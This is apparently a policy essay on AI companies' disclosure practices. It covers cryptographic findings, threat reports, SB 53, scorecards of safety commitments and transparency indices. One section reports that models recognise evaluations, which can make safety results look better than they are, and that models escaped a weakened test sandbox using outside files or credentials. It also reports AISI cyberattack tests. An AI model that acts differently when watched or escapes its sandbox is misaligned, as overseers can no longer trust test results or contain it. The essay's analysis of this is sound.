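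Even naming a model can create an attention hazard if the model is unusually helpful to attackers and poorly protected. The FMF's brief is not quite consistent about this. It favours naming a model that is already public, so that outside experts can help reduce the risk, but elsewhere says researchers should not publish the name if the model has an exploitable flaw that could significantly increase biological risks. Withholding the name works for a closed model, because its developer can fix the flaw while the researchers wait. It makes less sense for an open model already in circulation, because the people responsible for defences need to know which model it is.

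### Unrepaired flaws

Under coordinated disclosure, the standard practice among security researchers, whoever finds a flaw tells those who can fix it, gives them time to do so and then publishes. The delay protects users, and the prospect of publication stops a company from putting off the repair indefinitely.

How long to wait before disclosing a flaw depends on how long it takes to fix. The safe-harbour proposal for AI researchers suggests 90 days as the usual limit. For a flaw that creates a biological risk, the FMF suggests waiting until the developer has fixed it or a set period has passed, and gives 12 months as an example. Even a long deadline is useful, because some flaws may never be fixed. There is good reason to issue a warning earlier if criminals may already be using the flaw, or if users may be able to protect themselves without knowing how it works.

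These rules are especially hard to apply to cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments private, because replacing a weak method across the internet takes years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. Publishing the attack carried little risk because it affected no working system. HAWK was still under review by NIST, the US standards agency, and its designers later withdrew it, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). Two sets of findings that came to light that autumn were much harder to handle.

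### The lattice papers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Two of NIST's "post-quantum" cryptography standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on lattice problems. They are meant to resist quantum computers, which could one day break the older methods that most of the internet still uses.

One paper describes a quantum algorithm for some of these problems. Its running time grows more slowly with key length than that of earlier attacks, so it is faster when keys are long enough. At the key lengths people use, it is far slower than attacks that are already impractical. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in the structured lattices behind the two standards. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but lack the regular patterns that the new attack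 exploits.

Anthropic had sent its findings privately to several cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. The US government also received drafts. An independent panel of 21 specialists, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published its assessment on the same day as the papers. The panel concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking either standard, and that delaying the switch to them would prolong reliance on older systems that are easier for a quantum computer to break. It also made several recommendations, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* summarises:

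- organisations should choose the highest security level each application can support;
- they should combine methods that rest on different mathematics, and design systems so that they can replace one method quickly;
- NIST should give priority to standardising a wider variety of methods.

NIST reached a similar conclusion on 3 December. It reaffirmed its confidence in the standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring the older methods, but gave no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

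The technical review went well, but the communication was poor. On 29 November an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the panel's new website, which promised a statement. The post had more than 1.9 million views by midday, and people guessed that somebody had broken the internet's encryption. The engineer replied that the panel was independent and that the post was not an announcement.

The same day, Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on the main paper, posted a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its title. Posting a hash lets you prove later that you knew something without revealing it now. But Hoskinson hadn't mixed in any random text, so others could test guesses until one matched. The title was out by 7:10 the next morning, according to the timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* on the blog thezvi.

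Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had obtained a draft, reassured people that day that the result did not affect Bitcoin or Ethereum. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that he later asked why that had been left to "random folks like me". Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) is kinder to those involved. She blames breathless commentary and notes the irony that people took a body set up to provide calm advice as evidence of a catastrophe.

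Kobeissi has the stronger argument. Two weeks was a short time to check difficult mathematics, and waiting let readers get the papers and an expert verdict together. But nothing in the five questions required Anthropic to stay silent about the verdict once rumours had started. It could have announced the publication date and said that the papers posed no practical threat to systems in use. Because it also knew about something worse, it could not honestly have said much more than that.

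### The findings that remain secret

OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today. The companies wrote that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

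Three days earlier, on 2 December, the NSA and two other US bodies had told the public that recent AI advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA warned that the discoveries, together with quantum computing, were a "significant threat". ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* quotes a security executive, Steve Povolny, who thinks the two statements concern different questions. Nobody can read everyone's messages today, but a spy can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it when better methods arrive. A medical record or a military plan may still be sensitive by then.

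The companies were right to issue a public warning and withhold the methods from almost everyone. To repair an ordinary software flaw, the manufacturer needs to know exactly what is wrong. Here the repair is to switch to the post-quantum standards, which a bank can do without knowing how the old cryptography fails, whereas an attacker needs the methods.

The difficulty is that the secret has to last for years. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to migrate their own systems by the first half of 2027. US agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on encryption keys, the end of 2031 to change digital signatures on those systems, and 2035 to change the rest, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, wants organisations with valuable data to finish their most urgent work by the start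 of 2031. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, so others may well find them before these deadlines. Secrecy gives organisations time to prepare, but they will waste it if they treat "no immediate threat" as permission to wait.

Defensive measures can also hint at where weaknesses are. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used method based on elliptic curves. This doesn't prove that the weaknesses are in P-256, but anyone searching for them will have noticed the announcement. There is no good way to avoid giving such hints, because holding back the defensive measures would leave users exposed.

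It is harder to see why the companies withheld the dates. The exact day could conceivably reveal something about which model made the discovery, but an attacker would learn almost nothing from the month. Publishing the month would let others judge whether "promptly" meant two days or two months, a fair question after OpenAI's delay in Australia.

Telling the government was necessary, but the NSA is an awkward recipient. It both spies and protects secrets, so it could fix an unpublished weakness or exploit it. There is no public evidence that it has used these findings, but a developer that reports such a flaw only to an intelligence agency is relying on that agency to put defence first. Telling a civilian body such as NIST and a few independent cryptographers as well would reduce the risk, but would make the flaw harder to keep secret. The joint statement mentions no outside reviewers, though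 Ollie Whitehouse, the technical director of Britain's NCSC, has called the discovery "valid".

Accounts differ on how far the NSA tried to restrict AI cryptography research at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP story in Khaleej Times, cites a *New York Times* report that the agency asked both companies to suspend the research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a request to leave such work to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency. The companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That is probably true, but it isn't an argument against small teams, which would let the work continue while limiting how many people could leak a method.

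Chris Peikert, a member of the CIRG, wants AI companies to report failed attacks as well as successful ones. The CIRG has asked them to share which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent attacking each one. These reports are valuable because a method that has withstood a determined attack by a strong model deserves more trust. But a complete public list of such methods would also show which ones were missing, and those may have undisclosed weaknesses. While some weaknesses remain secret, companies would do better to publish failed attacks on the new standards, which everyone is supposed to adopt, and share other failed attacks in confidence.

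### Data on malicious users

Publicizing an influence campaign is often part of countering it. OpenAI's October 2026 report on the Russian and Iranian campaigns therefore disclosed a good deal, including the fronts, how the operators worked and some of what they told their superiors.

Detailed reports let outsiders correct a company's errors, as researchers did after OpenAI overestimated a campaign's reach in 2024. If OpenAI had reported only that it had disrupted a foreign operation, researchers could not have checked the claim.

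The October report left out the number of banned accounts, so readers can't tell whether the campaigns involved a few people or a few hundred. One reasonable argument for leaving out the exact figure is that operators who had run 40 accounts and read that OpenAI had banned 30 would know it had missed ten. A range, such as "fewer than 100", would give readers a sense of scale without helping the operators much.

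Privacy also limits what developers can responsibly disclose. Companies can produce threat reports only because they can read what their users type, including what innocent users type. The Russian front was a research centre with real local employees who, according to OpenAI, apparently did not know who they were working for. Naming the centre was justified because other people were still at risk of being deceived, but naming a junior researcher there would have harmed someone who may also have been deceived.

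A company should need stronger evidence to name a person than an organisation, and should normally ask for a response first. In Europe, data protection law requires a legal basis for sharing personal data and limits the data shared to what the purpose requires. A rival company trying to recognise the same operators can usually do so from technical traces, such as web domains and patterns of activity, without whole conversations. Police may need names, but a company that sends them every suspicious conversation is conducting surveillance for them, so outside emergencies it should generally wait for a legal request.

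### What SB 53 requires companies to publish

The law already requires developers to disclose some safety information. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights, responds to incidents and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

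Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must describe the model's intended uses and any restrictions on it. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can put this information in a system card, the document companies already publish with a new model to describe its tests, abilities and risks.

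A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. It must also keep the full version for five years. For example, a company may black out the name of a pathogen, but it has to tell readers something like "we have removed biological details that could help an attacker".

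Marking redactions is better than omitting material silently, since readers can at least see where the gaps are. But a company could stretch the term "trade secrets", which is a commercial category, to cover test methods that merely look bad. No one has to approve a redaction in advance or confirm that it was necessary. The five-year rule gives investigators something to examine later, although they would first need a reason to look.

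The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* explains that under SB 53, California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check. The state still has to settle important details, such as how much a framework must contain. STREAM's outside statements would be a good addition. If a company redacted a test result for public safety, an independent evaluator could confirm in the same document that the missing material was hazardous and supported the company's conclusion. SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so an improvement in California might spread.

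### Whether secrecy about security protects anyone

Companies have the strongest case for withholding information about their own security. Details such as which staff can access a model's weights, what triggers an alarm and where the backups are could help someone steal the model. This doesn't mean a company must also withhold whether it has alarms.

Wang and colleagues checked what the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024 about three protections for model weights: cybersecurity practices, programmes to detect insider threats, and limits on access. Eleven companies disclosed none of the three, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed two. Only Anthropic mentioned an insider-threat programme. OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and access controls.

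No company disclosed all three protections, but each was disclosed by at least one company. This weakens the claim that such statements are too dangerous to make. If Anthropic can mention its insider-risk programme, it is hard to see why a rival with a similar programme can't.

The comparison has limits. It measures only what companies published, and a company that published nothing may still have excellent security. Some of the 11 companies mostly do not develop their own models, so they had less to protect. The comparison also does not prove that the disclosures did no harm, since a thief who used them would be unlikely to say so. Governments and customers most need to know about companies with weak security, but those companies might also have more to lose from describing their security honestly.

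Companies that say nothing about their security protections should have to justify their silence, because the statements they are withholding are so general. A thief would learn almost nothing from "We monitor for insider threats", but a lot from the rules that trigger an alert. A developer could publish a list of its protections, the standard it applies and the date of its last outside assessment, and share the configuration only with auditors and government specialists. If it thinks even that is too revealing, an auditor who has seen the full system could publish a short statement that the protections exist and work.

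## Whether companies have kept their promises to share

The companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 have mostly kept their promise to set up channels for sharing information. It is much harder to tell whether anything useful has passed through them, because the commitments required the companies to publish almost nothing about it.

### How the 2023 commitments scored

Wang and colleagues, researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, made the most thorough check. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and gave each of the 16 signatories a point for every indicator it met. They counted only evidence that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or news reports. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%),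 and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. Results varied widely across the four indicators for the commitment to share information.

| What the company had to show | Companies that got the point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It had set up or joined a forum for sharing information | 16 |
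| It shared information with other companies | 9 |
| Its forum shared information about risks | 7 |
| It shared non-public information with a government | 2 |

All 16 companies had promised to establish or join a forum, and they got the first point because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group set up by NIST. But a company could earn this point without sharing any information with the other members.

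Wang and colleagues did not automatically give Consortium members the point for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, because it was unclear whether the Consortium did so. Seven companies got the point, largely because they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Even giving them the point seems generous, since the FMF's confidential exchange began only in March 2025, after the study's cut-off date.

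The test for sharing with governments was stricter, and did not count selling AI to an agency, testifying to Congress or answering investigators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, direct access to their models. These agreements are better evidence of sharing than membership of a consortium, but they don't show what the government learned.

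Excluding the forum point lowers the companies' score for information sharing from 53% (34 of 64 points) to 37.5% (18 of 48).

The companies did worse on the promise to reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses, averaging 34.4%, and eight scored zero. A lack of public evidence is a stronger sign of a broken promise here than it is for confidential exchanges, because a bounty attracts reports only if researchers know about it. A company with no public sign of a bounty probably had little or no bounty program.

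To meet the indicator on empowering trust and safety teams, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection did so. OpenAI missed the indicator despite regularly publishing reports on misuse. No company met the indicator on supporting initiatives that help citizens understand AI, including its abilities and limitations. This is one of the harder failures to excuse, because a company can do such work openly without revealing anything useful to attackers or rivals.

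### What the scores leave open

The six members of the FMF took the top six places, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, since the FMF publishes guidance on putting safety commitments into practice, but all six had also signed the commitments in the first round, in July 2023. The only other company in that round, Inflection, scored 36.7%, and one company is too few to separate the effect of joining the FMF from that of signing early. Companies that were already more open may also have been more likely to join, and parts of the commitments hardly applied to signatories that develop few models of their own.

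Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a low score does not prove that a company broke its word. The companies promised public reports in only one of the eight commitments, so a company that had privately warned the government about a dangerous model could have received no points for doing so.

High scores call for similar caution, because the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even if the company's other conduct undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with Thorn and NCMEC, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also can't show what the companies would have done if they hadn't signed.

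Some of the scores would probably be higher now. Google and Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI test their models, which would raise the number of companies that meet the study's standard for sharing with government from two to four. California and the EU now also legally require some incident reporting that was once voluntary.

### What companies' safety frameworks promise

Many developers have since made more detailed promises in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 of these frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Each framework was scored from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria, drawn largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed the scores. Firm wording such as "we will" earned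 a higher score than "we may".

The median framework scored 18% overall, but that figure reveals almost nothing about information sharing. The criterion on sharing with other companies and governments carries only about 0.4% of the total weight, so it has to be read separately:

- Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90%.
- Amazon scored 75%.
- Google DeepMind and Nvidia scored 50%.
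- Meta, xAI and Cohere scored 25%.
- OpenAI, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver scored 10%.
- Magic, a start-up, scored 0%.

G42's score deserves some caution, because SaferAI helped write its framework, as the assessment discloses.

Anthropic did well because its policy said what it would share and with whom. For example, it promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than its standard ones. OpenAI's framework mentioned working with government and industry but did not specify what the company would share.

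These scores measure what companies wrote down, which can differ a great deal from what they do. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may do more or less than its framework says. OpenAI got 10% even though it was one of the first two companies to let the US government test its models. The six members of the FMF signed the same sharing agreement, but their scores range from 10% to 90%. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that would normally contain them.

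Companies can also rewrite their promises. In its February 2025 framework, xAI said it would notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain circumstances. By August, xAI said only that it "may" do so, and its score for information sharing fell. In February 2026, after the assessment had closed, Anthropic replaced the policy on which its 90% score was based, so the promise behind that score may have changed.

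All 12 companies scored zero on a related criterion because none had promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. An evaluator could therefore have excellent access to a model but no written assurance that the public would see an honest account of the results.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader, grading nine companies from A+ to F in six areas. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies using 37 indicators, though not every expert graded every area. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

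Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and Meta a D+. Alibaba Cloud, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai got a D, while DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral got a D-.

The name of this category is a little misleading. Five of its ten indicators measure whether a company signed or took part in something, such as the institute's own survey or a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Others cover the company's policy lobbying and how openly its leaders discuss extreme risks. Only one is mainly about reporting serious incidents and warning governments. A good grade may therefore reflect a willingness to sign up for things, much like the forum point in the White House study.

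In its survey, the institute asked whether a written policy required the company to notify authorities if tests showed that a model was too risky to release under its own rules. OpenAI replied that it had "no written requirement to notify any external body". Google DeepMind pointed to its framework, which says that the company will "aim to share" relevant information with the appropriate authorities. Both companies got B-. Because the experts chose their own weights, readers can't tell how much either answer affected the grade.

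Mistral told Axios that the index's approach penalises developers of open models, whose customers decide how to adapt the models and can build in the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). It also argued that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe is itself a risk. Mistral's objection is reasonable for the parts of the index that test a model's built-in safeguards, but less convincing on information sharing, because a company that releases a model openly can still report incidents and publish a safety framework. In 2024, Mistral promised to publish such a framework when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, but the index found that it had not done so.

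There are other reasons to read the grades carefully. Axios notes that the Future of Life Institute, which issues them, has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its graders share its concerns. The institute also says it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

The table compares the three sets of results for the FMF's members.

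| Company | All eight White House commitments, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Written promise to share with companies and governments (Stelling and colleagues) | Information sharing, June 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 10% | B- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 90% | B+ |
| Google | 77% | 50% | B- |
| Microsoft | 73% | 10% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 75% | Not graded |
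| Meta | 67% | 25% | D+ |

Anthropic does well on all three measures, but most of the other companies do better on some than on others. These results are largely compatible, because the first measure counts published evidence of action, the second grades the wording of a promise and the third combines several kinds of openness. None of the measures records how many warnings a company sent, who received them or how long they took to arrive.

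### What would make a promise checkable

The clearest failures in these studies are failures to publish documents, which outsiders can check without inside information or a long argument about what the promise meant. Grok 4 came out without a model card. Stelling and colleagues named six companies, including Mistral and Inflection, that had promised a safety framework in Seoul but had not published one.

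Promises to share information privately are harder to check, but the problems that Wang and colleagues ran into suggest four things that would help.

Naming a specific action in a promise matters because a promise to send a warning guarantees that someone learns something, while a promise to join a forum does not. Naming the recipient matters too, because the researchers had to decide for themselves whether sharing with a consortium run by a government body counted as sharing with the government.

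A promise to share information also needs a deadline, either a fixed date or a set period after a particular event. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 30 days after discovering it. Few people would call that prompt, but the 2023 commitments set no deadline for sharing, so the delay did not clearly break them.

Finally, the company has to publish some evidence that it did what it promised, though this need not include the information itself. Wang and colleagues suggest that a company report what it has done about each commitment six months after signing.

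The 2023 promise to work toward sharing information about "attempts to circumvent safeguards", which include jailbreaks, fails on all four counts. The right-hand column shows how a company in the Frontier Model Forum could rewrite it. The 14-day figure is only an example.

| | The 2023 clause | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Work toward" sharing information | Send the prompts and a severity rating for every serious jailbreak |
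| Recipient | Companies and governments | CAISI and the other members of the FMF |
| Date | None | Within 14 days of reproducing the jailbreak |
| Published evidence | None | A yearly count of serious jailbreaks, reports sent and days taken, which an outside auditor has compared with the company's records |

The rewritten version would not suit every company that signed in 2023. Ten of the 16 do not belong to the FMF, and a company that mainly builds on other developers' models may have few jailbreaks of its own to report. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend writing commitments for particular companies or stages of the supply chain.

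More recent promises meet some of these conditions. Anthropic's promise to notify the US government named an action, a type of recipient and the event that would trigger the notice. That event appears to have happened in 2025, when the company put extra protections around its most advanced model. But the public would need Anthropic or the government to confirm that the company sent the notice. The deadlines added to the Joint Commitment of September 2026 should let outsiders see whether each company has hired an auditor.

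A company could still keep a checkable promise without being much help to anyone. It could rate most jailbreaks as minor, or stop looking for them and truthfully report that it had found none. The auditor would need to check a sample of the ratings and how much testing the company had done. Otherwise, a company that looked hard and reported 40 serious jailbreaks could appear less safe than one that had barely looked.

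## What the public learns about what models can and cannot do

Most people who learn about an AI company's test do so from a news story. By then the company has summarised the result in a system card, outside evaluators may have published their own findings, and a journalist has chosen what to report. Readers can get the wrong idea even if everyone involved was honest.

### One result on its way to the reader

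In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. Their system card included a figure on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its other safety results will make it look safer than it is.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how Anthropic got the figure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated behaviour tests. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Opus 5.5 and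 35% for Mythos 5.1.

The first loss came in Anthropic's system card, which, according to cheema, gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The 43% figure hardly matters if the model only became a little more polite, but if the model held back from doing something harmful, the card's other results may be too favourable.

Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), opens by reporting that the model had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Safety has its own section further down. The company also disclosed in the announcement that the models expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than its other recent models did, which made it harder to judge how they would behave in real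 use.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) highlights a different result in its headline. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off test environment, and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The article also reports the models' suspicion and Anthropic's caution about it, but people who read only the headline won't learn about either.

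The headline claim that behaviour improved is probably correct. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same test-awareness scores, yet Opus 5.5 left the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. This suggests that awareness alone does not explain the difference, but the evidence is weak because the two measures come from different tests. It would be more useful to know the escape rate in runs where the model showed no sign of recognising a test.

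### What outside evaluators add and leave out

Outside evaluators can fill some of these gaps. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions described the model's ability to speed up the company's own AI research as "in line with current trends", which does not show how large the effect is. In November the evaluator METR estimated, with many uncertainties, that Anthropic's internal models were roughly doubling the pace of the company's AI progress, according to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report.

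But evaluators' reports can have gaps too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes METR's Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided non-public information and let METR publish without their approval. These terms were unusually good, since none of the safety frameworks that SaferAI assessed guaranteed evaluators the freedom to publish without approval. Even so, the published report leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission. The paper proposes giving developers only narrowly defined rights to redact and having evaluators explain whether the redactions affect their conclusions. It acknowledges that extra demands could make companies less willing to take part.

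A British government test from April 2026 shows how the press handles caveats. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. UC Today reported that the model completed 22 steps on average, compared with about 16 for a still earlier Claude model.

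The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* explained these limits. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* included the main caveat, "weakly defended", in its headline but mentioned the seven failures only below the headline.

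In May AISI tested a newer version, which finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The Decoder's headline this time was *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* simulations. That is accurate if "clear" means succeeding once, and an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. But many readers will take it to mean that the model reliably succeeds, when it failed at Cooling Tower seven times out of ten.

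### What developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest measure of what companies tell the public. It covers developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. When the Brazilian magazine Exame published *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* in October 2026, the latest edition it could report was from December 2025.

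*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use after release. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent that searched for material they had missed. Two people separately scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to their disclosures, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

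The final average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 but slightly above the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The 2024 and 2025 averages are hard to compare because only nine indicators stayed the same and the researchers made several others stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that only 30% of the companies approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

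The overall score covers many subjects that have little bearing on a model's abilities, such as water use and data workers' pay. The indicators on testing are more relevant.

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of ability tests, published at release | 12 |
| The risks it considered when developing the model | 9 |
| The outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
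| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its ability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
| How far its training data overlaps with the test questions | 0 |

The last row weakens the first, because a model that was trained on the test questions may be recalling answers, and outsiders can't tell how often this happens. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) found a similar lack of detail in a larger collection of published results. It compared 180 cases in which a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported the same model's score on the same test. On average, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and the developers supplied 0.0%.

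The five Frontier Model Forum members in the Index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from an excellent one. Specific questions still seem to get companies to disclose more. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect model weights from theft, some for the first time in response to the Index's questions.

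These results describe the companies' main models as of May 2025. Most of the companies have since replaced those models. SB 53's disclosure rules have also taken effect since then, so more than four companies might now disclose risk tests.

### Why abilities get more attention than limits

Wan and colleagues give a commercial explanation. High scores on ability tests help sell a model, while publishing a risk may help someone who later sues the company. Companies also have safety reasons to withhold some risk results, such as the information hazards discussed earlier, but those reasons don't apply to disclosing that a model often gets dates wrong.

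Part of the difference comes from how testing works. One success proves that a model can do something, but to show that it can't, testers have to rule out that a better prompt, more time or better tools would have helped. A negative result may also be out of date within weeks, as happened with Cooling Tower between April and May 2026. Journalists therefore run a greater risk of being wrong when they write that a model "cannot" do something than when they write that it can.

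Companies readily publish some limits, especially those that make a product look safe. In the September system card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It also wrote that the model was much less capable than its human researchers. Both statements are useful and support the decision to release the model. The public has more often had to rely on outsiders to learn about weaknesses that make a product less useful, such as the errors about voting that researchers found in October. No signatory of the White House commitments got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

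### The dispute over a CRISPR-like discovery

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual biological system in bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The system resembled CRISPR, a bacterial system that scientists adapted to edit genes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the finding a "Claude-led discovery" that the company suspected "could represent a new gene editing mechanism". Shares in gene-editing companies fell soon afterwards, according to *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News.

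Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme and filed a report. The company's scientists then analysed the system and tested it in the laboratory.

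Outside academics quickly qualified the claim. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but said they did not demonstrate gene editing. Nobody yet knew what the system did. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that the agents had expert guidance, since four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists. He thought AI was better at finding needles in haystacks than at making imaginative breakthroughs. Others were more impressed. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing" in Anthropic's news release, and Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought that letting a model judge for itself what was interesting marked a real shift.

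Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, made the sharpest challenge, calling Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as his own unpublished work. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that he told the *New York Times* he had first found the enzymes in 2022. He had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation to Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. He thought his material might have reached the model through training, but considered it more likely that existing knowledge and human direction had played a larger part than Anthropic suggested.

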